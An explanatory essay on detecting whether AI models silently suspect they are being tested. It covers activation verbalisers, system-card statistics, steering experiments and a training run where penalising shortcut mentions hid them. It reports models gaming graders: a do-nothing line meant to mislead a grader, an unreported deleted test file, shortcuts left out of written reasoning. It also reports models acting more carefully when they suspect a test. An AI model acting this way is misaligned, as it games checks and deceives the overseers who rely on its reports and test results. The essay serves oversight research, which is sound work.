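Evaluators usually assume that a model treats a test like ordinary work. If it recognises the test and takes more care than usual, the result is a poor guide to how it will behave with customers. Large commercial models have the concept of a test, since they can explain what one is and write one on request. The question here is whether that concept is active during a particular task, even if the model never mentions being tested.

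Developers have mostly judged whether a model notices it is being tested by counting how often it writes that it suspects a test. After the release of Claude 4, *nostalgebraist's shortform* criticised Anthropic for relying on such a count. Anthropic had counted only spontaneous remarks in a single evaluation, so the low count didn't show that the model rarely noticed.

### Turning activations into sentences

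In May 2026, Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which describes a way to look for a model's unspoken suspicions. Two models, both starting as copies of the model under study, are trained together. The verbaliser receives the studied model's activations at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activations from those paragraphs alone.

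Let h be the original vector of activations and ĥ the rebuilt one. The error is the squared distance between them:

error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to small errors. The overall score is like the R-squared for places and dates, where 1 is perfect, and the trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Nobody knows what the activations mean, but this training doesn't require anyone to tell the verbaliser. The verbaliser can write whole phrases, whereas the Jacobian lens gives single tokens. It also isn't asked a question, so it can't pick up hints from one, as an activation oracle might.

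This training doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To avoid this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries of ordinary texts written by Claude Opus 4.5. Later they shuffled the verbaliser's descriptions, reworded them and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

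### Signs of suspected testing in Claude Opus 4.6

The researchers applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6. From each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens in the model's responses and had the verbaliser describe the activations there. Another model judged whether each description referred to a test, and a transcript counted if at least one description did. Two of the researchers marked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97%.

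Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports signs that the model suspected it was being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs to fix. These signs appeared 16% of the time in a test of whether the model does damage while coding, for example by deleting important files. The figure was under 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

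The model mentioned its suspicions far less often. It never did so in the destructive-code test, and did so in at most 5% of the SWE-bench transcripts. The readings exceeded 5% in ten of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

With 50 descriptions per transcript, about 26% of transcripts would count even if each description had only an independent 0.6% chance of referring to a test, so the 26% figure doesn't mean that Claude suspected a test a quarter of the time. But the real conversations went through the same procedure and hardly ever counted, so the difference between the two settings needs another explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only for such comparisons.

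The method can also miss a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In a blackmail scenario much like the one in the emotion experiments, the model mentioned a test more often than the readings detected one. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, so a sample of 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage. But the verbaliser's descriptions didn't reflect the suspicion even right next to a remark about testing.

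### Independent checks and false descriptions

Some readings have led researchers to findings they could confirm. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, as though the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language. They searched the training data and found examples of this kind.

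In another check, a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's description and put both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations, the model gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random direction. So an unspoken concept of reward was probably affecting the answer. But small changes to the prompt altered the effect, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

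Whether a model suspects a test can't be checked directly, so the researchers varied how strongly it should suspect one. They steered the model with a direction computed from prompts that announce a test. Adding the direction raised the readings on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered them. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. The readings fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

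The increase after steering is the weaker result, because any verbaliser that can detect the idea of a test should report that idea once researchers have added it to the activations. The decrease is more informative because it suggests that the original readings depended on something the model was already representing.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a couplet about a carrot, the verbaliser quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Its statements were more often right when they concerned general themes rather than details, and when it repeated them at several neighbouring tokens, so one description out of 50 is weak evidence about any single transcript. Further training made the descriptions more informative but didn't reduce the rate of false statements.

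Researchers can check a statement about the text against the text itself, but not a statement about what the model suspects. The method is also slow because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to run it on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### A belief, or a text that looks like a test

Some of the descriptions that counted as signs of suspicion were about the format of the text, such as "Consistent with swebench task format" from SWE-bench and "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" from GPQA, a science benchmark. A model might represent a question as exam-like without predicting that the answer will be graded, just as a person can notice that a letter from their bank reads like a scam without believing it is one.

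The verbaliser may tend to mention format. Its first training summaries came from Claude Opus 4.5, which was prompted to list what a language model would need to predict the next words, with the text's genre given as one possibility. The verbaliser is also a full language model that knows about benchmarks, so if the activations represented only chemistry and four lettered options, it could infer that the text was a benchmark question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it might add such inferences.

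A description from the blackmail evaluation, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", comes closer to a belief. But those words came from the verbaliser, not the model under study. Davidson's difficulty with the dog applies here too, because the same activations might fit "this is a test", "this is fiction" or "this resembles articles about tests of AI", and a single description isn't enough to tell which is right.

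The control conversations offer some evidence that the readings reflect more than resemblance to a safety test. They included real user messages that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempts to get around the model's safeguards. These messages look much like safety tests, but their readings were also low.

Rewriting prompts to be more realistic can't show whether the readings reflect a text's resemblance to a test or the model's belief that it is one, because it reduces both the resemblance and the model's reason for the belief. Researchers could separate the two by comparing a version where a user pastes a question in exam format and explains that it describes a real sample from their lab with one where a user asks the same thing casually after saying that a grader will score the answer. Readings that follow the format mostly reflect resemblance, while readings that follow the explanation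 are closer to a belief. A model may sensibly doubt what a user tells it, so the researchers would need many versions.

A belief should also make a difference to what the model does.

### Spoken and unspoken suspicion in other models

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared spoken and unspoken suspicion in automated audits, where another model plays the user in invented scenarios. The researchers left out scenarios that openly mentioned testing or monitoring. They applied a verbaliser at the marker that opens each of the model's turns, and separately checked whether the model mentioned a test in that turn. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card, gives the full breakdown:

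| Share of turns | Reading refers to a test | Reading doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Model mentions a test | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Model doesn't mention a test | 6.5% | 83.0% |

The readings for the other 9.4% of turns were unclear. At least one of the two methods found something in 7.6% of turns. Someone who relied on the model's own remarks would have missed most of these, or 6.5% of all turns. But the readings missed most of the turns in which the model did mention a test. One likely reason is that the readings came from the start of the turn, and the model may have become suspicious only as it wrote.

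The verbaliser's readings showed suspicion of a test in 6.8% of turns, including turns where the model also mentioned it, but in about 29% of conversations, because a conversation has many turns. In a control set of about 2,700 turns from Anthropic's own coding work, seven readings referred to a test, and the model never mentioned one. A probe trained to detect the same suspicion agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, so the exact rates are uncertain.

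In one of the audits, a customer of a fictional credit union asked to add a beneficiary to their accounts, and some of their remarks hinted at suicidal thoughts. The model gently offered the number of a crisis line. In its written reasoning, the model treated the customer as a real person in distress, but in the verbaliser's descriptions the exchange was a safety test. Both could be accurate, because a model might recognise the kind of scenario and still respond as though the customer were real, which is what Anthropic wants it to do.

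To see whether the suspicion affected behaviour, the researchers subtracted directions for test awareness from an early version of the model. It then misbehaved moderately more often, mainly by going along with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception and power-seeking hardly changed. Subtracting random directions had smaller effects or none. So something along the test-awareness directions makes the model more careful, but those directions may partly represent caution in general.

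*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a simpler experiment that needed no access to activations. Peralice gave two later Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut cheating from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. Both models had just read about a benchmark, so the concept was presumably active in both, but it clearly changed behaviour only in Fable 5.2. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls it tentative.

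Later system cards report higher figures. According to Digital Applied (2026), the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 found unspoken awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of cheating the grader. The model was right that its work would be graded, since these were training episodes. In 6% of episodes it was trying to exploit the grader, and it almost never mentioned grading.

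For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic counted only the cases where the readings linked a suspicion to a particular choice by the model. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The 43% isn't comparable with the 29% for Mythos Preview, because the method and the definition both changed. cheema mainly objects that the card doesn't estimate how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. This is a serious omission, because if suspicion makes a model more careful, the audit results will look too good.

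### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can change the share of its suspicions that a model mentions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to get a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

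A penalty for mentioning shortcuts could train a model to leave them out of its reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a solution earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses 0.5 if the reasoning mentions a shortcut. An honest attempt that fails earns 0. A shortcut that passes earns 0.5 if the reasoning mentions it and 1 if it doesn't. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so it would favour taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

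*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that wasn't part of any model Google released. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

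These figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in some period at the start, and that the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as their signs did:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Taken without mention | 112 | 459 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Frequency of shortcut words (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |

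Shortcuts had risen by about a quarter, but someone who counted the words would conclude that they had fallen by three fifths. Counting the shortcuts that the reasoning mentions at all would be less misleading but would still show a fall of about 10%. On these figures, most of the drop in words came from the model writing less about each shortcut or using different words for it.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. But it is only one small run, and both the 11.2% and the 36.4% depend on how well Google could recognise shortcuts that the model hadn't mentioned.

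Cywiński's team deliberately trained the hint-giving models to withhold a word, while this model learned something similar by accident. But the figures don't show whether the concept of a shortcut was still active when the model took one without mentioning it. The model might still have recognised its shortcuts, or it might have begun to take them without recognising them as shortcuts.

In two cases from the training of Mythos Preview, the activations suggest that the model recognised what it was doing. In one, the instructions ruled out macros, which are small automated scripts. The model used them anyway and added a line to its code that did nothing, "No_macro_used=True". Its written reasoning didn't mention a grader, but the verbaliser's output described the line as a way to mislead one. In the other, the model deleted a test file and didn't report it. The verbaliser's descriptions referred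 to grading at about a tenth of the tokens, and a sparse autoencoder feature for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion. Anthropic didn't test whether these representations affected what the model did.

Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, showed that a model can behave differently on test-like tasks even when its written reasoning has no detectable mention of testing. They trained models to add type hints, which are notes in code about what kind of value a variable holds, more often when a task looked like a test. They then resampled the written reasoning until they could detect no mention of testing. The main model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often on test-like tasks, and a smaller model used them 65 points more often. Because the researchers trained the models to behave this way, the experiment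 doesn't show how common such habits are in other models.

### What a search for words can establish

A search for words is still useful if it looks for remarks about the model's own situation rather than for a single word. Coding models constantly write "test" because programs have tests. The researchers checked the two transcripts of real coding work in which the Opus 4.6 readings had referred to an evaluation, and found that both were conversations about designing one.

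If a model writes that its task is probably a safety test, it has the concept of a test and was using it at that point. Whether the model believes the remark is less certain, since the hangman experiments showed that models can confirm a secret word they never chose. A remark about a shortcut is easier to verify. If the model writes in its reasoning about copying the expected answers into the program, a reviewer can check the program for them.

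False alarms also seem to be rare. In the control set for Mythos Preview, the model never mentioned being tested in about 2,700 turns. When something happens in none of n independent cases, its true rate is probably below 3/n, or about 0.1% here. In the audits, the model mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns, at least ten times as often. Turns within a transcript aren't independent, so the factor of ten is approximate.

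A word search also takes little enough compute to run on every transcript, while a verbaliser takes too much. For each transcript the search finds, evaluators can remove the detail that made the model suspicious, run the scenario again and see whether the behaviour changes.

The number of hits is only a minimum, because:

rate of mentions = rate of the behaviour × share of cases mentioned

Mentions can fall because the behaviour becomes less common or because the model mentions a smaller share of cases. In Google's run, the behaviour became more common while the share mentioned fell. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The absence of a penalty removes one reason for the share to fall, but there may be others. Cheng, for instance, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its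 reasoning.

Developers can estimate the share of shortcuts that a model mentions in its reasoning by checking a random sample of its work without using the reasoning. If reviewers find 40 shortcuts in the code and the reasoning mentions 25 of them, a word search of the reasoning can find at most about five in eight shortcuts. Developers would have to repeat the check after each round of training, because the share may have changed.
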